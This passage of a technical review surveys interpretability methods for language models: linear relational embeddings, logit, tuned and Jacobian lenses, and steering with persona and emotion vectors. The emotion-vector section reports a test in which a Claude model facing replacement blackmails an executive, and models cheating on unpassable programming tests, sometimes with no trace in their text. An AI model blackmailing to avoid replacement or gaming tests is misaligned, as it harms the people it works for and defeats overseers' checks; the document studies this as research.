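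They also doubt the experiments. The MLP swap removed 46.7% of the preference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return one particular answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a partial shift from one of them can matter.

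The two groups disagree less than it seems, because both find the information in the same place. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, their trained direction changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The reply gives a good reason not to rely on removing the disconnected part as a test, but it is less helpful in explaining why a direction would have an effect when the whole activation has none. The evidence is reassuring for LRE edits because they act on the residual stream, but it doesn't fully apply to them because they come from inverting a matrix rather than swapping natural values.

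### Frequent facts are more linear

GPT-J can name both capitals and constellations, but an affine map fits only the capital relation well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) traced part of this difference to the training data. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes OLMo's training text. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence and fitted LREs to eight checkpoints from different stages of training.

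The average co-occurrence of subjects and objects correlated with edit success at 0.82, more strongly than subject frequency (0.66) or object frequency (0.59) alone. Average edit success exceeded 90% once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Success depended on this count rather than the stage of training, so a common relation could already have a good map at an early checkpoint.

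A model can know a fact without this kind of linear structure. For example, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression on OLMo that uses LRE scores and the model's probabilities to estimate how often an object appeared in the training data. On GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% without the LRE scores. Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

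These results are correlational, since they analysed existing training runs and did not change how often particular facts appeared. The link also looks weaker in the newer OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. They counted co-occurrences by whole document and measured faithfulness instead of edit success, and either choice could explain some of the difference.

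### Does linearity depend on how the model happens to be built?

Two models can give identical predictions with different internal vectors. For example, we can multiply every final activation by an invertible matrix M and every output vector by the inverse transpose of M. All the dot products stay the same, and therefore so do all the probabilities. If the first model satisfies o = Ws + b for a relation, with s and o both final-layer vectors, then the second satisfies

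Mo = (MWM⁻¹)(Ms) + Mb

The map is different but still affine, so the relation is linear in both models.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proved a more general version of this. The models it covers may have different numbers of dimensions, and their vectors may contain parts that never affect a prediction, which can differ nonlinearly between two models with the same output. Still, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none.

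The result suggests that linearity can reflect what a model has learned to predict rather than an accident of training, which is consistent with the influence of training data. But we can't use it to predict which relations will be linear. It also concerns final-layer vectors and exactly equal distributions, whereas LREs start from middle layers and separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions.

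### Predicting linearity without the relation

In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues proposed that linearity depends mostly on what the subject's activation already evokes. They tested this with the entity lens, an adaptation of the Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives over general text. For a country, the entity lens works as follows:

1. Put other countries into the prompt "{} is known for" and compute the Jacobian from each country's activation to the final one.
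2. Subtract each of those countries' activations from that of the country of interest, multiply each difference by the corresponding Jacobian, and average the results.
3. Convert the result into a ranking of all tokens, and find the rank of the answer the model would give to the actual question, such as its capital.

The lens never uses the question or any example answers. On OLMo-3-7B, the median rank was about 7 for capitals, where the LRE's faithfulness was 88%, and about 32,000 for company CEOs, where faithfulness was 5%. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was 0.74. It rose to 0.78 after controlling for how common the answer tokens are and how many subjects share each answer.

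The exceptions are mostly relations with very few or very many possible answers. A first name isn't "known for" its gender, but an LRE can still predict the gender fairly well when there are only two options. The father and mother relations have the opposite problem, because nearly every person has a different answer.

The correlation of 0.74 is also the highest among seven models; the other six ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. On GPT-J and one Qwen model, simply decoding the subject's activation with the output vectors predicted faithfulness better. That Qwen model's correlation was only 0.34 with the original prompt and rose to the reported 0.66 after a line break was added at the start. For two relations about years, the tokenizer split off the space before each year, so the LRE initially got a perfect score for predicting a space. Leaving that error in would have reduced the OLMo correlation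 from 0.74 to 0.42.

Within a single relation, the lens predicts much less accurately which facts the LRE will get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, so a correct prediction there means little. The lens output can also fit a different person with the same surname. For the actor Barry Sobel, it gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better.

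They then tested which part of an LRE is specific to its relation. They combined the constant from the capital map with the matrix from another relation's map, and tested the result on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries. Swapping in the largest-city matrix also gave 12, the currency matrix gave 6, and the constant alone gave none. So the constant seems to determine the kind of answer, while the matrix mostly provides information about the country. They chose β = 3 after looking at many of the same countries, but repeating the largest-city swap with 500 different constants gave similar results.

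This matters for editing because an LRE edit uses the matrix but not the constant. If the matrices for two relations are largely interchangeable, an edit that changes a country's capital might also change its largest city. The causality score would not detect this, since it measures only whether the intended answer ranks first. After one edit changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, GPT-J generated text describing Siri as a success within Google Maps.

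## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens: finding directions by their effect on the output

A linear relational embedding covers one relation, that a researcher must choose in advance. A lens turns any middle-layer activation into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so the researcher can look for concepts without naming them first. Each word in the ranking has a direction in activation space, along which the researcher can edit the activation.

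### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats a middle-layer activation as though it came from the last layer. The model's own logits are

logits = W_U · norm(h_ℓ + everything later layers add)

where norm is the final rescaling step and the rows of W_U are the vocabulary's output vectors. The logit lens simply drops what the later layers add:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

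This works reasonably well on GPT-2, where the predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it is unreliable on several other models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

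There are two likely reasons. The later layers' additions may be far from zero on average, so leaving them out would remove a constant that the output depends on. The coordinates also drift between layers, so a direction that represents one thing at layer 5 may represent something else at the last layer. Both problems would affect early layers most, because more layers come after them.

The errors are also systematic. The average probability the lens gives each token over many texts should be about the same as the model's. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two average distributions was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

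### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with one affine map per layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's coordinates into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and choose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

loss = E[ Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) ]

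where p is the model's final prediction, q is the lens's prediction and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is again the KL divergence. If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the lens gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.28 bits.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the actual next word, so it isn't rewarded for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens across the models tested, and with much less bias. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA.

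### Causal basis extraction

A lens that predicts the output well could still do so from information that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure called causal basis extraction. They define the influence of a direction v on a function f as

σ(v; f) = E[ KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) ) ]

where r(h, v) sets the activation's position along v to its average over the dataset. They use the average instead of zero because a lens might depend on a large constant value along v that carries no information about the text. The procedure has three steps:

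1. Search for the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens's prediction.
2. Search again among directions perpendicular to those already found, and repeat.
3. Ablate each direction in the model itself, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the model's own prediction moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model. But even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

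This is good evidence that the lens depends mostly on information the model uses. But I don't think the 0.89 correlation measures only shared mechanism, because ablating a direction along which activations vary a lot is a bigger edit and tends to disturb both outputs. Comparing these results with those for the directions of greatest variance would show how much of the correlation comes from this effect.

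The lens's output and the model's output can also change by the same amount in different ways. Belrose and colleagues therefore took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M, replaced the activation's values along them with values from another text, and checked whether the lens and the model shifted towards the same words. Agreement was higher at later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

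### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it is poorly suited to showing the intermediate steps. For example, a prompt might require the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. If a middle-layer activation already contains enough information to predict "red", the tuned lens minimises its loss by outputting "red" rather than "Mars".

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a lens that needs no such objective. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute one matrix per layer from the model's derivatives:

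J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], averaged over t, all t′ ≥ t, and prompts

The derivative says how a small change to the activation at position t of layer ℓ changes the final activation at position t′. Including later positions means that the lens can pick up words the model might produce further on, as well as the next one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then decodes an activation as

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

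where softmax turns logits into probabilities. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. The method resembles the averaged Jacobians of linear relational embeddings, but it averages over general text and not over examples of one relation.

Averaging over prompts separates an activation's usual effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular context. Suppose that moving along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every prompt, but raises the logit of "eight" by 5 only in the ten prompts out of a thousand that ask about legs. On one of those ten prompts, the direction seems to represent "eight". Averaged over all thousand prompts, its effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.05 for "eight".

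Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The exact number does not seem critical, since the Jacobian lens revealed intermediate steps better than both older lenses with just ten prompts, and more data brought modest gains.

Each word y has a lens vector v_y = J_ℓᵀγ(y), where γ(y) is its output vector. If we add a small vector δ to the activation and set aside the final rescaling, the logit of y changes on average by

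γ(y)·J_ℓδ = v_y·δ

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along v_y. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, the lens vector is therefore the steering direction that increases y's logit fastest across contexts, to first order. Steering along it can also change other tokens' logits. For example, adding v_spider changes the logit of "ant" by v_ant·v_spider, which the method does not constrain to be zero. Park and colleagues, by contrast, chose their editing vectors to leave independent concepts unchanged.

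### Swapping two concepts

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors, v_s for the source and v_t for the target, into a matrix V. They compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, exchange the two coordinates, and write the result back. The edit works out as

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5). The coordinates are 2 for the source and 0 for the target, and swapping them gives h′ = (1.2, 1.6, 5). The third entry doesn't change because the third axis is perpendicular to both vectors. The dot product of h and v_t is 1.2, but only because v_t overlaps with v_s, and the pseudoinverse removes the effect of that overlap.

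The formula also predicts that a swap will fail if the source's coordinate is initially no larger than the target's, because the edit then can't move the activation towards the target.

### Changing an intermediate step

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the J-lens at middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 two-step questions and randomly chosen targets from the same category. The swap made the predicted new answer the model's top word 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

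The "spider" vector might already contain some "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If so, swapping the intermediate concept should work at the same depth as swapping the answers, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier.

Any representation of the concept might also work equally well. To test this, the researchers built a second representation without the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting vector into a weighted sum of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for only 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then tried swaps on 90 questions.

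| What they swapped | New answer as predicted |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| Part built from lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the original concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

So a small part of the vector has most of the effect. The 6% is slightly harder to interpret, because holding the lens coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. The last row shows that these coordinates outweigh the remainder when the two conflict, but it does not quite show that the remainder has no direct effect.

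Arithmetic provides a stricter test. When Sonnet 4.5 solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its intermediate values are 21 and 42. If later steps operate on these values, replacing 42 with 63 should give 63 + 7 = 70, and replacing 21 with 63 should give 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. Both swaps made the predicted answer far more probable. The vector for 63 therefore does more than push the model towards saying one particular number, since it favoured different answers depending on which value it replaced. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen without these lens vectors.

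The method is less reliable when one swap has to work for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the subject of a prompt, for example France with China, and tested whether the model's answers about capital, language and continent all changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts, and swaps between numbers in none of 48. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. As the formula suggests, most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the edit.

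### Readable but unused

The swaps also showed that the lens can read out information that has no detectable role in some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages and, at the tokens of the question that followed, swapped the model's representation of the passage's language for that of another language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After a swap to French, the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

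The edit didn't change the passage's tokens, and later positions can attend to them directly. So the result shows that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the edited coordinates at the question, but it might still depend on lens vectors elsewhere.

A similar experiment used the length of a line of text. When the model had to state the length, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke lines when continuing the text, but the lens showed no numbers in that case, so the swap probably barely changed the activations. The absence of numbers is more informative than the swap's lack of effect, because the model clearly used the length to break its lines.

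### What survives a broad ablation

For a wider test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most probable next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. They tested three ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

Even the widest range barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on summarising, translation, analogies, trivia questions and writing sonnets fell well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

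Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens vectors support flexible reasoning more than routine processing. The last comparison fits this well, but the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. Most of the tasks the model could still do require it to choose from a few options or copy words from the prompt, while most of those it failed require it to produce new words. Trivia questions often need only one step of recall, so the model's failure on them is easier to explain by the need to produce new words than by a need for flexible reasoning.

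In a more targeted ablation, the model had to give an answer other than the one a sentence implied. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model had to name a different country. By definition, removing the "France" vector should on average make "France" less probable. But across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's vector at early-middle layers made the model about five times as likely to give the forbidden answer. Suppressing a different concept from the same category by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The model apparently needs the early "France" signal to avoid saying "France", so a lens vector's average effect is not a safe guide to its effect on a particular task.

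### One lens predicts, the other is computed

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map to the last layer | None | Affine, trained | Linear, average of derivatives |
| Predicting the model's output | Middle | Best | Worst at most layers |
| Revealing intermediate steps | Middle | Worst | Best |

Gurnee and colleagues ranked the lenses by testing them on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-step questions, but much better on multilingual and rhyme-planning prompts. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as ablating the vectors from either of the other lenses. Swaps along the J-lens vectors also succeeded more often in all three Claude models.

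This comparison favours a method designed to show intermediate steps, and the tuned lens is still better for finding how early a model settles on its answer. But in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of its improvement in prediction over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

The 0.89 from causal basis extraction is compatible with Gurnee and colleagues calling the tuned lens's objective correlational. Causal basis extraction shows that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also affect the model's output. It doesn't show that the tuned lens's vector for the word "spider" is the direction the model uses to represent spiders, and an edit along a word's vector depends on that match.

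### Limits and work on open models

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for words of more than one token from the average activation just before each word appears. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the vectors for the names' first tokens could not do. But the new vectors sometimes show the answer early, as the tuned lens does.

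A word in the ranking is also weak evidence that the model is representing that specific concept. For example, after the model read "shark", the ranking contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The ranking doesn't show how its words relate to one another either.

Derivatives describe small changes, but a swap can be large, so experiments have to show whether an edit works. In roughly the first third of the layers, the rankings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts the model could put into words, or whether an average derivative across so many later layers fails to find them. Even at the best layers, lens vectors account for less than 10% of the variance of activations, so the model may be computing something important when the ranking is unremarkable.

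Most of this evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public, but Anthropic has released code for computing the lens on other models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and contributed to the invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The J-lens's advantage may not hold everywhere, since plain logit-lens decoding beat Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens on two open models.

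## Persona vectors: steering with a difference of averages

The Jacobian lens has a direction for every word in the vocabulary, but none for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A simpler way to find a direction for a trait is to average the activations on text that shows it and subtract the average on text that doesn't. This method needs only examples, and it is the baseline that sparse autoencoders have to outperform.

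### Subtracting two averages

At a chosen layer, the steering vector is

v = E[h | trait] − E[h | no trait]

and steering adds c times this vector to the activation, as before.

Suppose activations have two entries. Two sycophantic answers have activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two frank answers have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 1). With c = 0.5, steering adds 0.5v to the activation (1, 0), which gives (2.5, 0.5).

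If the first entry tracks agreement with the user and the second tracks cheerfulness, steering with this vector changes both, because the sycophantic answers in the sample happened to be more cheerful. The usual fix is to use pairs of texts that differ in the trait and as little else as possible.

Researchers normally choose the layer and strength by trial. Middle layers tend to work best, and too much strength makes the text incoherent. A given c means little by itself, because activations vary in length between layers and models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore use

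h′ = h + cμ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer. Here c = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love". In GPT-2 XL, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the difference to the model's activations on other prompts. At the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings without making them worse on other sentences.

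The results on toxic language were more modest. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a Meta model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On LLaMA-3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency.

A vector from one pair of prompts includes everything that distinguishes those two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over many pairs to reduce the noise from irrelevant differences. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question but end with different answer letters. For each pair, the method takes the activation at the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracts the activation at the other letter. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

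Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours. Steering worked best at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. In the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy was an exception, because adding and subtracting its vector both lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively.

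Panickssery and colleagues tested for side effects using MMLU, a test of general knowledge, reduced to two options per question. They conclude that steering has little effect on MMLU performance. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The lowest value came from subtracting the hallucination vector. Since guessing scores 0.5, the drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. However, this measure can fall without any answer changing, so the model may only have become less confident.

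### The safest direction when the labels are wrong

A probe trained on the same examples would usually give a different direction, so it isn't obvious that the difference of averages is the one to steer along. In December 2023, Belrose argued on EleutherAI's blog for using the difference of averages when the researcher's labels don't quite match the concept in the model. For example, the labels may mark statements as true or false while the model represents whether most people believe them.

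Suppose the best linear readout of the model's own concept is η(x) = β·x + α, where β is unknown, and that η predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. Suppose also that the loss is convex, and that raising the score never increases the loss on a positive example or reduces it on a negative one. Let δ be the difference between the class averages.

The first step is to show that β·δ is positive. This number is the average score of the positive class minus that of the negative class. Suppose it were zero or negative:

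1. Replace each score with the average for its class. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss can't rise.
2. Replace both class averages with the overall average. This raises the positive class's score or leaves it alone, and does the reverse for the negative class, so again the loss can't rise.
3. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption.

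The converse also holds. Any β with β·δ > 0 beats constant guessing after a suitable rescaling and choice of α.

Adding a vector u to the activation changes η by β·u. If u = δ, this change is positive for every readout that meets the assumption, but if u points in any other direction, it is negative for at least one of them. In the example above, a researcher might steer along (1, 0) instead of (3, 1) to avoid the cheerfulness. If the readout were β = (−1, 4), which the assumption allows because β·(3, 1) = 1, adding (1, 0) would lower the model's score by 1.

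The argument guarantees only the sign of the change. The effect may be arbitrarily small, because a readout with a tiny β can still do slightly better than guessing. The argument also doesn't limit side effects. A researcher who knew β would get the largest effect from an edit of a given length by steering along β. Because η is linear, adding δ should change the model's score for the concept by the same amount on every input, which makes the variation between inputs in real experiments more surprising.

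### The persona vector pipeline

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying the difference of averages to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Their procedure starts from a description of the trait in plain English, so it needs no existing dataset of labelled answers:

1. Write one system prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it.
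2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts. One question used for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail either test.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over answers, and subtract.

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, among other models, and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge after checking its scores against human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed the same protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, and measured the effect of steering on a separate set of 20 neutral questions.

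Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait *natural* if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it, *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10, and *intractable* if it starts low and stays there, or if no usable vector can be found. The table gives the number of traits of each kind, in that order, and the average gain in points at the highest steering strength.

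| Domain | Qwen3-8B, counts | Gain | gpt-oss-20b, counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 18.4 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General character (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 8.1 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Carrying out tasks (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 3.8 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 2.4 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b omit "evil" because the model refused to write evil answers, which left nothing to average. The gains are averages over several layers, so the gain at the best layer would be larger. The largest gains were for traits that these models don't normally show, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

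Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, however well the vector works. To test whether the model depends on the vector for a trait it already shows, researchers would have to subtract the vector and see whether the score falls.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general character traits. In some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they had alone, but only when both were steerable. Traits the model shows by default never dropped in this way, perhaps because they score highly without an added vector.

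Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at many stages of OLMo-3-7B's training and found usable ones after 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the early and late vectors share a component, but each early vector is mostly orthogonal to its later counterpart.

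Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning. The idea is that if training moves a model's activations along the sycophancy vector, the model has probably become more sycophantic. Unlike in steering, the vector only measures a change that training makes. A good prediction would be useful as a warning, but it would not show that movement along the vector caused the new behaviour, since training changes much else at the same time.

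### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al.) applied similar arithmetic to 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated features, they then removed from the resulting vectors the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

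The researchers' first steering experiment tested whether these vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The model chose between every pair of 64 activities, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They also measured how strongly each emotion vector was active when the model processed text about each activity. The Elo scores had a correlation of 0.71 with activation of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation of the "hostile" vector.

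They then steered only on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector.

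Across 35 emotions, the correlation measured before steering predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85). Few steering studies test advance predictions this directly. However, the 35 emotions are not independent tests, because their vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. That single contrast could produce much of the 0.85. The edits were also large, at half the length of a typical activation.

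A second set of experiments used much smaller edits. In one scenario, which tests for blackmail, the model acts as a company's email assistant and reads that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. The table shows the results at a steering strength of 0.05.

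| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The increases in blackmail are more informative than the decreases. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so almost any disturbance to the model might reduce it. A disturbance would not as easily explain why reversing the sign of a vector reverses its effect.

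The same two vectors affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Raising the steering strength along "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a reader of the transcript would not have noticed the cause.

Stronger steering did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Steering along "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which blackmail declined because the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate could have mistaken the decline for an improvement. Steering also had side effects in ordinary conversation, where adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic and subtracting them made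 it harsher.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most of these results are averages, which can hide inputs where steering fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs, applying contrastive activation addition to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-option questions. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. *Steerability* is the slope of this difference against steering strength.

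The slope varied widely within every dataset. In several, it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that adding the vector made the intended answer to those questions less likely. The average effect in such a dataset can still be positive if the gains on the other questions outweigh these losses.

Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the format of the answers. In some datasets, steering worked much better when the intended answer was "A", and in others when it was "B". Many datasets also showed a difference between "Yes" and "No". These differences remained even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the data used to compute the vectors.

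A simple calculation suggests why the letters matter. If the layers after the edit were linear, adding v would change the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" by the same amount k on every question. If k were positive, steering would help when the intended answer was "A" and hurt equally when it was "B". Steering can work in both cases only if the later layers combine the vector with information about which letter stands for which answer. They often do, but probably not completely. Belrose's argument doesn't rule out such failures, because it covers only the model's internal score for a concept, not the steps from that score to an answer. In many datasets, however, answer format explained less than half of the variation.

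Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found similar failures on 36 datasets with the same Llama model in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best.

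### What predicts success

How well steering works depends more on the behaviour than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that the steerability of the datasets had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Vectors that worked well also tended to keep working when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't normally do.

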